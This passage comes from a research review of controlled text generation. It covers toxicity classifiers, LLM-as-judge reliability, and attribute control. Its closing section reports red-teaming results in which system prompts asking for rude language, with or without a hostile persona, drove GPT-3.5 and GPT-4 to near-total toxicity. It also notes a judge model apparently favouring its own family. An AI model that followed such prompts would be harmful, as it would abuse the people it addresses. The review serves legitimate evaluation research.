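| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 97.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B chat | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

The average scores of four systems are within two points of each other, and changing the classifier can change their ranking. GeDi's score ranges from 81% to 97.6% depending on the classifier, and it ranks first by majority vote but third by average score.

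GeDi's low DeBERTa score likely reflects the classifier's weakness on one class. On a test set of reviews, DeBERTa recognised only 73% of that class, apparently the positive reviews, while T5 recognised 97%. GeDi was nearly perfect at writing negative text but less consistent at writing positive text, so DeBERTa may have misread some of GeDi's positive outputs. The DeBERTa classifier also came from the Prior CTG project, and Prior CTG scored highest on it. Averaging the scores of three classifiers reduces this kind of advantage but does not remove it.

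DExperts scored close to 50% with all three classifiers, no better than chance, although its developers had reported 95.4% on the same neutral openings. A working system seems unlikely to score so close to chance with all three. Multi CTG was also at chance on every measure, with 50.1% on two sentiments, 24.9% on four topics and 12.5% on the eight combinations. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's code as a black box, and the control may never have been properly switched on for these two systems, a possibility they don't investigate.

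Only six of the twelve systems could be matched with originally published results, which gave eight comparisons. Five scores were worse than first reported and three were better. The correlation between the original and new scores was 0.31, which isn't statistically significant, but it rises to about 0.74 without DExperts. The original results may therefore be a better guide than the 0.31 suggests, provided that the software runs as intended.

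Lorandi and Belz also show that averaging accuracy across attributes, as earlier papers often do, can overstate how well a system controls them together. Prior CTG averaged 75% accuracy on sentiment and topic, but only 54% of its outputs had both requested attributes.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems beat general chat models. This fits their topic results, where LLaMA-2 reached 56% and Prior CTG 84%. But all three topic classifiers were trained on the same news dataset, and a chat model has to infer what that dataset's editors meant by "World". Both chat models also date from 2023. The study used no human raters and didn't test toxicity, for which the classifiers are probably less reliable.

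### When a classifier meets unfamiliar text

Domain shift, which Ashok and Póczos tried to avoid when training classifiers, can also distort grading. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, set out formally why this happens. Let h be a prompt, x a text that the model might write in response, and y a label that is 1 if x is toxic and 0 if it isn't. They assume that the true relationship between a text and its label, p*(y | x), is the same whatever the prompt. A perfectly controlled model would then draw its outputs from

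p(x | h, y = 0) ∝ p(x | h) × p*(y = 0 | x)

Nobody knows p*, so developers fit a classifier q(y | x) to a labelled collection D. They choose the q with the smallest training loss:

loss on D = average of −log q(y | x) over the labelled texts in D

What matters in use is a different quantity:

loss on h = average of −log q(y | x) over the texts that the model writes after prompt h

The first loss can be small while the second is large, because q may rely on a cue that is correlated with toxicity in D. Suppose 90% of the toxic comments on a forum contain grammatical errors and only 10% of the civil ones do. A classifier that labels a comment toxic whenever it contains a grammatical error is right 90% of the time. If the language model never makes grammatical errors, the same classifier labels everything it writes civil, including insults.

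Zheng and colleagues created a severe version of this case. They used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the harmless comments in the test data. The ordinary classifier had learned to treat these mistakes as a sign of toxicity, so its accuracy on the test data was 6%, far below chance.

Their proposed remedy is to divide the training data into several "environments", such as comments from different websites, and look for a classifier that works equally well in all of them:

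minimise the sum of the losses over all environments, provided that q also has the smallest possible loss in each environment separately

A cue that works on only one website fails this condition. The condition is hard to satisfy exactly, so practical methods add a penalty to the loss, such as one that grows as the losses in the environments become more different. In the grammar experiment, using environments with different numbers of errors raised accuracy from 6% to at most 16%, so the classifier still relied heavily on grammar.

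Developers often don't know which cues are misleading, so Zheng and colleagues propose a method called EVIAN. It first destroys the meaning of each text by scrambling the words or keeping only information such as the commenter's identity. A second classifier then predicts toxicity from what remains. Any success must come from misleading cues, so grouping texts by the classifier's predictions gives environments in which those cues differ in strength.

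Zheng and colleagues tested this on realistic text by training classifiers on online news comments and applying them to GPT-3 outputs that human annotators had labelled. One set of outputs continued prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the other came from a template that had people in various professions make provocative statements. The ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 0.54 on the first set and 0.16 on the second. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The invariant methods brought no significant improvement unless the researchers tuned them on samples of the test text. With that tuning, the best version cut the loss on the template outputs from 1.02 to 0.69, but its F1 score was still only 0.18.

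Perspective had the same problem. Its agreement with the annotators was 0.36 on the first set and 0.15 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *RealToxicityPrompts* reported a milder version of this in 2020, when Perspective agreed with the researchers' own judgements on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

If toxicity scores change when prompts become adversarial, the model may be behaving differently, or the classifier that assigns the scores may be making different mistakes on unfamiliar text. To separate these effects, researchers need human labels for at least a sample of outputs from both ordinary and adversarial prompts.

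### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API is the most widely used toxicity classifier, but it will remain in service only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it won't help users move to another one.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Sixty-one used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* argues that researchers should never have depended so heavily on a tool they didn't control. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions, and it announced only some of the changes. It had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded insults change, but nobody could cite or recover the version that produced a published score.

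The effect on results was large. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 5,000 of the original 25,000 sentences remained in the most toxic quarter of the scale. They also rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method that was a few months old. Its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was the same.

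A researcher who scored a new system in 2023 and copied the older systems' figures from earlier papers would therefore have seen an improvement that didn't exist. Rescoring also changed the rankings on HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models. Of the 37 models listed at the time, 13 had a different toxic fraction after rescoring and 24 had a different rank. A drop in toxic fraction from 0.107 to 0.090 moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd, because the models in the middle of the table had similar scores.

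GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts was 52% in Liu and colleagues' tests but 38% in Zhuang and Sun's. Version changes may help explain the gap, but differences in the prompts or in the size of GPT-2 could also have contributed.

Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all the outputs in a comparison at the same time, which will be impossible with Perspective from January 2027. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so developers will be able to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective on that text. But the archive can't be used to score a new model's outputs, so comparisons based on Perspective can't be extended to later models.

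### Replacement classifiers and language models as judges

Detoxify, which Korbak and colleagues used, is the most popular open alternative. Anyone can keep a copy of it, so its scores are repeatable. But it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and its documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of tone. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model behind it can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as input along with the text, so evaluators can define "toxic" to suit their purpose, but evaluators with different policies will measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures.

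Many researchers now use a general language model to grade text. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten such judges with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, for a total of 120 designs per attribute. They compared the judges' ratings of 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity with the average ratings that ten to fifteen people gave on a scale from 1 to 7.

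The judges' average ratings were close to people's. A typical design's average was 0.07 points from the human average for sentiment and 0.16 points for toxicity. On toxicity, Perspective was off by 0.82 points and Detoxify by 1.03, and both rated the sentences as less toxic than people did. Errors in opposite directions could cancel in these averages. On individual sentences, 83% of the toxicity designs were off by more than half a point on average, compared with 3% of the sentiment designs. People also agreed less about toxicity, so some of that error reflects real disagreement about what counts as toxic.

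The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff stretched the classifiers' scores from 0–1 to 1–7, which treats the probability that a sentence has an attribute as a measure of how strong the attribute is. People might rate a mildly rude sentence 3 out of 7, while a classifier that gives it a 0.1 probability of being toxic ends up with a rating of 1.6. Another language model, Grok 4.1, wrote all the sentences, and the study left out the most toxic ones, so it doesn't show how well the judges would rate outputs from adversarial prompts.

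Small design choices sometimes had large effects. Changing only the rating scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges took zero to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". No model was consistently the best judge. GLM-5.3 ranked first among the ten models in four toxicity designs and ninth in two others. Combining three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by about 35%.

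Measurement can become circular again when the judge is related to the model under test. When Gemini 3.7 Flash graded factual answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro in a separate experiment, nearly all of its mistakes were in the answers' favour. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may be biased towards answers from its own model family. A similar bias could distort attribute control if, for example, one company's models write the training examples, label them and judge the results.

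Judges can also change without researchers knowing. According to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026), Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026. An evaluation script that names the old model as its judge may keep running and return scores from the new one. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and otherwise open models with fixed versions. They also want researchers to publish the judge's prompt and settings, since repeating a measurement requires these as well as a saved copy of the model.

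## How well control works under ordinary prompts

Instruction-tuned models usually write text with the sentiment or topic a user asks for, as long as nothing else in the prompt conflicts with the request. They are less reliable when a request combines two attributes or specifies how strong an attribute should be. The main public tests cover models that were already old by late 2026. The newest are Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, from 2024 and 2025, in versions with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger and newer models probably do better, but these tests don't measure by how much.

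### Asking for an attribute and steering towards it

In 2024, Ashok and Póczos released ConGenBench, a collection of tasks for testing attribute control, and used part of it to compare nine ways of producing text. Two prompted instruction-tuned models for the attribute, one with a plain request and the other with two examples added. Four were decoding-time methods: FUDGE, DExperts, a variant of DExperts called Air-Decoding, and NeuroLogic, which drafts a likely continuation after each candidate word and scores the draft. For comparison, they included uncontrolled output, reranking (generating many outputs and keeping the one that a classifier scores highest) and human-written text.

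Each method produced one output per prompt, using 20 prompts for topic and 50 for every other attribute. Three paid raters scored every output from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency. The table gives the average attribute ratings for outputs from Mistral 7B Instruct.

| | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.44 |
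| Plain request | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.53 |
| Request with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.55 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 7.03 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 6.97 |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 |

The plain request did better than every decoding-time method on all four tasks, and its outputs were about as fluent. Ashok and Póczos tuned the settings of the decoding-time methods by hand but put no effort into wording the request, which for toxicity was little more than "Make the output nontoxic".

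The result also held for two other models, Falcon 7B and MPT 7B, on toxicity and sentiment. The team applied the decoding-time methods only to the base versions of those models, so instruction tuning could explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain much, since FUDGE scored about the same on the base version of Mistral (7.38) as on the instruction-tuned one (7.35).

The size of the advantage is harder to determine. Ashok and Póczos give an average standard deviation of 0.43 for the toxicity ratings but don't explain what it measures. If it describes the spread across the 50 outputs, the gap of 0.51 between the plain request and FUDGE is much too large to be chance. If it describes the uncertainty in each average, the gap could easily be noise. The agreement across three models and several tasks is therefore better evidence than any single gap.

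The ratings also cover a narrow range. Base Mistral with no control scored 6.48 for non-toxicity, less than 1.5 points below the person's score. The toxicity prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts*, where about a fifth of the openings are toxic, so a typical sample of 50 contains ten or eleven toxic ones. There was probably little toxicity to avoid on most of the others.

The human baseline consists of short continuations written by one person, the first author, who had also tuned the methods and written the examples. Ashok and Póczos describe it as an approximation of average human performance, not the best that people can do.

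A high attribute rating doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense. When asked to continue "And ignorance of them contributes" with positive sentiment, the model wrote "to the overall quality of life" and then praised education. FUDGE continued with a remark about the corruption of manners, which is negative but follows from the opening.

Some requests were harder, such as writing an ironic story, on which the model scored 7.65 and the person 7.91. FUDGE needed 14 hours to write five such stories, so the team left the decoding-time methods out of that task. The model did even worse on hard constraints. On the toxicity prompts, when asked to write exactly five words, it did so in 12% of attempts, and it never met a request for exactly two verbs.

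Lorandi and Belz found a smaller advantage for prompting, or none. A plain request to LLaMA-2 nearly matched the best specialised system on sentiment but fell far behind on topic. However, the two studies share only one specialised system, DExperts, and it may not have been working properly in the later study. Prior CTG, the best system on average, uses learned prefixes. Ashok and Póczos dropped that approach after it did poorly on sentiment.

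The requests and the judges also differed. Ashok and Póczos asked only for positive text, while Lorandi and Belz also asked for negative text and didn't test toxicity. Human raters can go by the ordinary meaning of "world news", while the classifiers in the later study applied one news dataset's categories. Results also depend on how the prompt is built. When Lorandi and Belz added two examples to the request, LLaMA-2's sentiment score fell from 91% to 82% and Falcon 40B's from 80% to 66%.

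### Requests in a thousand wordings

Both studies used only one or two wordings per request, but users phrase requests in many ways. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set called CoDI-Eval, which is meant to capture this variety.

They began by writing 20 seed instructions for each task, with a slot for the attribute. They showed GPT-3.5 eight of these at a time and had it write similar ones until there were 100. They then filled the slots and had GPT-3.5 rewrite instructions drawn at random from the pool. Half the time it had to use a basic style, such as formal, concise or casual, and a fifth of the time a more unusual one, such as sarcastic or poetic. Otherwise it could rewrite freely. It could also change the attribute's part of speech, so that "generate something with a strong feeling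 of positivity" became "I need some positive text, please". Each rewritten instruction went back into the pool and could be drawn again.

CoDI-Eval has 1,000 instructions each for sentiment, topic and combinations of the two. The sentiments included positive, negative, neutral and six emotions, such as fear and joy. On a standard measure of variety, CoDI-Eval scored 145, compared with 27 for an earlier test set and 180 for a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Chen and colleagues read 600 of the instructions, across all tasks, and found that 98.7% expressed the intended request.

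The toxicity test did not include the rewriting. The team took 203 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* that the dataset's makers had labelled as challenging but whose own toxicity scores were below 0.5. They combined each with 20 ways of asking for a non-toxic continuation. These openings are harder than most ordinary prompts but not openly abusive.

For sentiment and topic, the score is the share of outputs that a classifier accepts. On samples of GPT-3.5's outputs, the classifiers agreed with people 94.5% of the time for sentiment and 98.5% for topic. The toxicity score is much stricter, because a model passes on an opening only if all 20 of its continuations score 0.5 or less on Perspective API. If each continuation independently has a probability p of being toxic, the pass rate is (1 − p)²⁰. A model that writes toxic text 1% of the time passes on 82% of openings, and one that does so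 5% of the time passes on only 36%. The last column of the table is an estimate of p, calculated from the pass rate. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Both together | Toxicity test passed | Toxic continuations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 70.2 | 93.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.0 | 95.1 | 76.1 | 88.7 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B chat | 82.5 | 90.6 | 64.7 | 83.7 | 0.9 |
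| LLaMA-2 13B chat | 85.9 | 91.4 | 68.6 | 56.7 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B chat | 78.8 | 90.0 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 2.0 |
| WizardLM 13B | 84.8 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 51.7 | 3.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 84.8 | 92.4 | 64.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B base | 63.5 | 70.1 | 38.7 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B base | 59.1 | 59.4 | 32.0 | 9.9 | 10.9 |

Vicuna, an open chatbot, scores much better on sentiment than on avoiding toxicity, but much of the gap arises because only the toxicity test requires 20 successes in a row. By the estimate in the last column, about 92% of Vicuna's continuations were non-toxic, compared with its 84.8% success rate on sentiment. If the sentiment test had also required 20 successes in a row, Vicuna would have passed about 4% of the time and GPT-4 about 17%.

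The two success rates still don't mean the same thing, because most text is non-toxic anyway. By the same estimate, about 87% of continuations from the base LLaMA-2 13B model, which has no instruction tuning, were non-toxic. Vicuna's 92% is therefore only a modest improvement, while GPT-4 produced toxic text perhaps one fortieth as often as the base model.

The estimates assume that every opening is equally risky. If a model's toxic continuations cluster on a few openings, its true rate is higher than estimated. GPT-4, for instance, failed on 13 openings, but the pass rule counts each as one failure whether GPT-4 wrote one toxic continuation for it or twenty.

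The pass rate also depends on how much randomness the sampling allows. Restricting the models more closely to their most probable words raised Vicuna's pass rate from 20% to 29% and LLaMA-2 13B chat's from 57% to 70%. The strict rule suits an operator who worries about rare failures, since a chatbot with many customers will insult a lot of them even if it insults only one in a hundred. But the rule makes small differences between models look very large.

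### Whether preference training explains the toxicity scores

Chen and colleagues conclude that only models with "alignment tuning" avoid toxicity well. By this they mean preference training based on people's judgements, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. On this account, instruction tuning teaches a model to produce a requested sentiment or topic but does much less to stop it writing toxic text.

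The LLaMA-2 results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. The 13B model passed on 6% of openings before its chat training and 57% afterwards, and the 7B model went from 10% to 67%. Chat training included both instruction tuning and preference training, so we can't tell from these gains which of the two was responsible.

WizardLM 13B is a better comparison because it also started from LLaMA-2 13B, but its developers tuned it on instructions, apparently without preference training. It passed on 51.7% of the 203 openings, five points below the official chat version. That difference is only ten openings and could be chance. When Chen and colleagues added five examples to each prompt, WizardLM scored slightly higher than the chat version, 62.6% against 61.6%. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore seems possible without preference training, at least at this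 size.

Preference training doesn't guarantee a high score either. The 7B chat model did better than the 13B one, although Meta trained them in much the same way. The three best models had all had preference training, but they were also among the largest and most carefully developed, so we can't tell from the table which of these factors explains their scores. A fair test would train two copies of one base model on the same instructions, then add preference training to only one of them.

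Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because a refusal passes as easily as a polite continuation, and preference training often makes models more willing to refuse. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the successful responses were refusals, so some of the best scores may be due more to refusals than to control of the attribute.

### Harmless changes of wording

CoDI-Eval averages results over many wordings and doesn't compare the original instructions with the rewritten ones. But GPT-4 produced the right sentiment for 91.6% of 1,000 varied instructions, so awkward wording caused failures on at most about 8% of them.

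Most direct tests of rewording come from classification, in which the model only has to choose a label. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, altered the instructions for three such tasks, one of which was judging the sentiment of film reviews. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, a smaller instruction-tuned model, and measured

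drop = 1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the original)

Replacing words reduced performance by an average of 17.4%, and changing individual characters reduced it by 7.7%. A model that was right 90% of the time would be right about 74% of the time with the replaced words. Llama 3's performance dropped by an average of 19%, compared with 6% for Flan-T5.

These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary typo or synonym, because an automated search picked the edits that did the most damage. Some edits also changed the instruction's meaning somewhat, and accuracy tended to fall more as the meaning shifted further. Asking the model to repair the instruction before using it reduced the average drop in accuracy by 42%. Training a model to make the repairs, and repeating them until the text stopped changing, reduced it by 59%.

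*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) tries to train models to be less sensitive to how instructions are worded. It pairs each instruction with a reworded version and adds a loss term that rewards the model for giving the two similar internal activations. The term also pushes apart the activations for examples that share an instruction but have different inputs, because otherwise the model could satisfy it by representing everything alike. On Alpaca, a 2023 model, the method raised average accuracy by 2.5% over ordinary further training on the same data.

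Those tests also used classification tasks. Alpaca became less accurate when an instruction contained misspellings, substituted words or a string of random characters at the end. The paper describes no such loss for paraphrases in the style of speakers of other languages, which are closer to the variation in prompts that real users write.

These results may not carry over to writing. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but requests for "upbeat" and "positive" text can lead to quite different outputs that both succeed. The clearest evidence from generation is the small GPT-2 experiment, where sentiment control fell by about 20 points when the wording was unfamiliar, but that model was far weaker than any in CoDI-Eval.

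### Several attributes at once

Every model in CoDI-Eval did worse when an instruction asked for a sentiment and a topic together. Some of this drop is expected, since there are two ways to fail. If GPT-4's failures on sentiment and topic were independent, it would satisfy both 91.6% × 93.5% = 86% of the time, but it did so only 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 would be expected to satisfy both 84% of the time and did so 76% of the time. For Vicuna, the expected rate was 78% and the actual rate was 65%.

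The attributes therefore seem to interfere with each other, although classifier error explains part of the gap. The classifiers agreed with people on 89.5% of the combined outputs, a lower rate than for either attribute alone. Some attributes are also hard to combine. For example, it's harder to write something that is clearly both frightening and about fashion than something that is only one of the two.

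*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger combinations of attributes on Llama 2. It used 17 attributes of emotion, style, tone and topic, with toxicity as a further category. Its method combines the word probabilities of several models, each fine-tuned for one attribute. Classifiers then score the draft, and another model turns the scores into rewriting instructions such as "slightly raise humor". A penalty discourages rewrites that disturb the other attributes.

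The full method improved modestly on a written prompt, with larger gains on elaborate stories, where prompting was weaker. Attribute accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.4% on short everyday stories and from 80.0% to 85.6% on more elaborate ones. Human judges also rated how well the stories matched the requested attributes. Out of 5, the short stories scored 4.73 with prompting and 4.74 with the full method, while the elaborate stories scored 3.24 and 3.65.

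Most of the older decoding-time methods did far worse than prompting in this comparison, with accuracies below 50%. The exception was Model Arithmetic, which combines the probabilities of several models and beat prompting on the elaborate stories with 84% accuracy.

Li and colleagues also requested two conflicting attributes, fear at a strength of 0.7 and joy at 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured strengths missed their targets by an average of 0.19 with prompting and 0.08 with the full method. For romance and love, which support each other, the errors were 0.12 with prompting and 0.07 with the full method. The full method had an advantage because it uses classifier scores to revise the text, while the prompted model gets no feedback.

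### Degrees of an attribute

People often want a little humour, or slightly more formality than in the last draft. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models for five levels of an attribute, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). They tested six attributes on three tasks with 75 examples each: writing arguments, continuing stories and turning structured data into prose.

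GPT-4.1 acted as judge. It compared the five outputs for an example two at a time, reading each pair in both orders so that position wouldn't bias the result, and its choices produced a ranking. The team then compared this ranking with the requested order using Spearman's correlation. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of outputs and d is the difference between an output's requested and actual rank. A perfect order gives 1 and a random one gives 0 on average. With five outputs, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9.

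The team next asked for specific levels of two attributes in the same prompt. They paired attributes that people can easily tell apart: humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. In the table, the number before each arrow is the correlation when the prompt specified one attribute. The number after it is the correlation when the prompt also specified a second attribute, whose level stayed the same across the five outputs.

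| | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour in stories | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Clarity in stories | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Formality in arguments | 0.92 → 0.56 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Average, all attributes and tasks | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.83 |

When asked to control one attribute, Gemma and Qwen followed the requested levels very well, except for clarity. Adding a second attribute made control worse for all three models. Qwen lost less than a tenth of a point on average, and Llama lost about a quarter. Labroo and colleagues call this interference a fundamental limitation of simple prompting, but Qwen's small loss suggests that it may be partly a weakness of particular models. Larger models, which they didn't test, might show less of it.

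Clarity was difficult to control even on its own. Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02, so the requested level of clarity had no consistent effect. This may be because instruction tuning rewards clear answers, which gives a model little training in being unclear on request.

A rank correlation shows only whether the outputs come in the right order. A model could score 1 with five texts whose differences are too small to matter to a reader. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the change. They gave Qwen3 8B numerical settings such as "formality: 2/7", and GPT-5-mini rated the strength of each attribute in the output from 1 to 7. If the model followed the settings exactly, each extra point requested would add one point to the rating. It added only 0.32, so moving from the lowest setting to the highest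 raised the rating by about two points instead of six.

Their alternative turns a phrase in the prompt, such as "formal", into a slider. At each step, the system runs the model once with the phrase and once without it, and uses the difference to adjust the next word:

P(next word) ∝ P(next word without the phrase) × [P(next word with the phrase) / P(next word without the phrase)]^λ

This is the general formula for decoding-time control, except that it replaces the separate classifier with the change the phrase makes to the model's own word probabilities. Setting λ to 0 removes the phrase's effect, 1 gives the ordinary prompted output, and higher values exaggerate the effect. Suppose the only possible next words are "mistaken" and "idiotic", and the phrase "be polite" raises the probability of "mistaken" from 20% to 40%. With λ = 2 it becomes 64%, and with λ = 3 it becomes 83%. The system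 needs no attribute data or extra training, but it does need access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

With this method, each extra point on the scale added 0.61 to the rating, nearly twice as much as with numbers in the prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues appear to have calculated this with λ ranging from −10 to 10, where negative values push the text away from the attribute. The finished sliders run only from 0 to 3, so the figure may not describe them well. The judge's agreement with human ratings was also only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

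Twelve people then tried to reproduce target texts using either the sliders and other on-screen controls or ordinary chat with the same model. Each target had four required properties, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Participants met an average of 3.61 of the four with the controls and 3.31 with chat. The difference is statistically significant but small, perhaps because people using chat could reword their requests until the text was close enough.

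## Prompts that invite toxic text

A base model tends to continue an abusive opening with more abuse because sentences on the web that start abusively usually end that way too. Instruction tuning weakens this tendency because the responses in its training data are nearly always civil, and preference training can weaken it further.

Such training can make abuse much rarer, yet the model may still produce it often after a hostile enough prompt. If training divided the odds of an insult by 20, a probability of 1% after a calm prompt would fall to 0.05%, but a probability of 80% after a furious one would fall only to 17%. Similarly, a decoding-time setting that works on a calm prompt can fail on an abusive one.

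Real training doesn't act so evenly, but research on how these models work internally fits the general picture. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, in four models. Earlier explanations held that it works by reducing the activity of "toxic neurons", units that make toxic words more likely when active. Yang and colleagues found that these neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect. Most of it came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same layers, which together outweighed the push towards toxic words. So the trained model can probably still write toxic text, and a strong push from the prompt or from later training might reverse the effect.

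### Base and instructed versions of the same models

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* tested seven open models on toxic and non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. It used the selection made for *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of trustworthiness tests for GPT models. It also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two of the models. "Highest score" in the table is the expected maximum toxicity.

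| | Toxic openings: highest score | Toxicity probability | Non-toxic openings: highest score | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.84 | 98.8% | 0.35 | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 0.56 | 62.8% | 0.22 | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.86 | 99.5% | 0.35 | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instructed | 0.66 | 79.3% | 0.19 | 4.7% |

Toxicity probability here is probably the usual measure, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. The paper describes it as an average score, but that can't be right, because an average can't be higher than the maximum of the same scores. If the models wrote 25 continuations per opening, as in *DecodingTrust*'s own tests, and every opening was equally risky, then about 16% of base Llama's continuations of toxic openings would have been toxic, compared with about 4% of instructed Llama's. On non-toxic openings,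 the rates would have been 0.9% and 0.1%. Instruction tuning would then have cut the rate to about a quarter after toxic openings and to about a ninth after non-toxic ones.

The continuations also tended to repeat the kind of toxicity in the opening, such as insults or sexual text, though the severity followed no clear pattern. The paper estimated how much each word of an opening contributed to the most toxic continuations, and nouns, including names for minority groups, ranked highest. But nouns are common in any text, and the analysis left out openings that drew mild continuations, so it doesn't establish that nouns provoke more toxicity than other words.

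Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) made a similar comparison in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, using 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were random openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 1,000 had scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. Each model generated only its most likely continuation, up to 50 tokens long, and a hate speech classifier scored it.

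After the severe openings, instruction tuning roughly halved the share of toxic continuations from Meta's models, from 15.2% to 7.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 14.0% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share fell much further for Google's models, from 8.7% to 1.5% for Gemma 2B and from 10.4% to 1.1% for Gemma 2 2B. How much toxicity remains therefore depends heavily on how the developer tunes the model. Llama 2's chat version did slightly worse than the base version on the random openings (2.8% against 2.2%) and on the hundred prompts about gender (15% against 7%), although differences that small could be due to chance.

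Published toxicity rates for the same model can differ widely. Instructed Llama 3.1 8B has a toxicity probability of 62.8% in the table above, but Kini and colleagues report that only 3.2% of its responses to the same set of toxic openings were toxic. Both figures could describe much the same behaviour, because a model that writes toxic text 3.2% of the time will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for about 56% of openings.

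Other differences arise because the researchers tested different things. Hawkins and colleagues used a classifier that counts only abuse aimed at groups such as religions or ethnicities, so it should exclude a lot of ordinary swearing. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) drew its prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, and found that the same Llama model gave toxic responses 39.5% of the time. Three other instructed models did so 34% to 38% of the time. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one study than between studies.

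### System prompts that request or forbid toxicity

System prompts can also invite toxic text. *DecodingTrust* tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared them with GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. With a neutral system prompt, the newer models were far less toxic. On toxic openings, the toxicity probability was 100% for GPT-3, 32% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for GPT-4. On non-toxic openings, it was 31% for the largest GPT-3 model, 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.3% for GPT-4.

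A system prompt that encouraged rude and toxic language eliminated this improvement. It raised the toxicity probability to between 98% and 100% for both newer models, even on non-toxic openings, where GPT-3's was only 31% without such a prompt. GPT-4 was somewhat more toxic than GPT-3.5 under this system prompt. *DecodingTrust* suggests that this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more accurately. If so, better instruction following makes a model more vulnerable to harmful instructions.

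The same project wrote 33 system prompts of several kinds to find the most effective. Plain requests for toxic language were more effective on average than prompts that gave the model a hostile persona, perhaps because the long persona descriptions were harder to follow. The most effective prompt combined a persona with a plain request.

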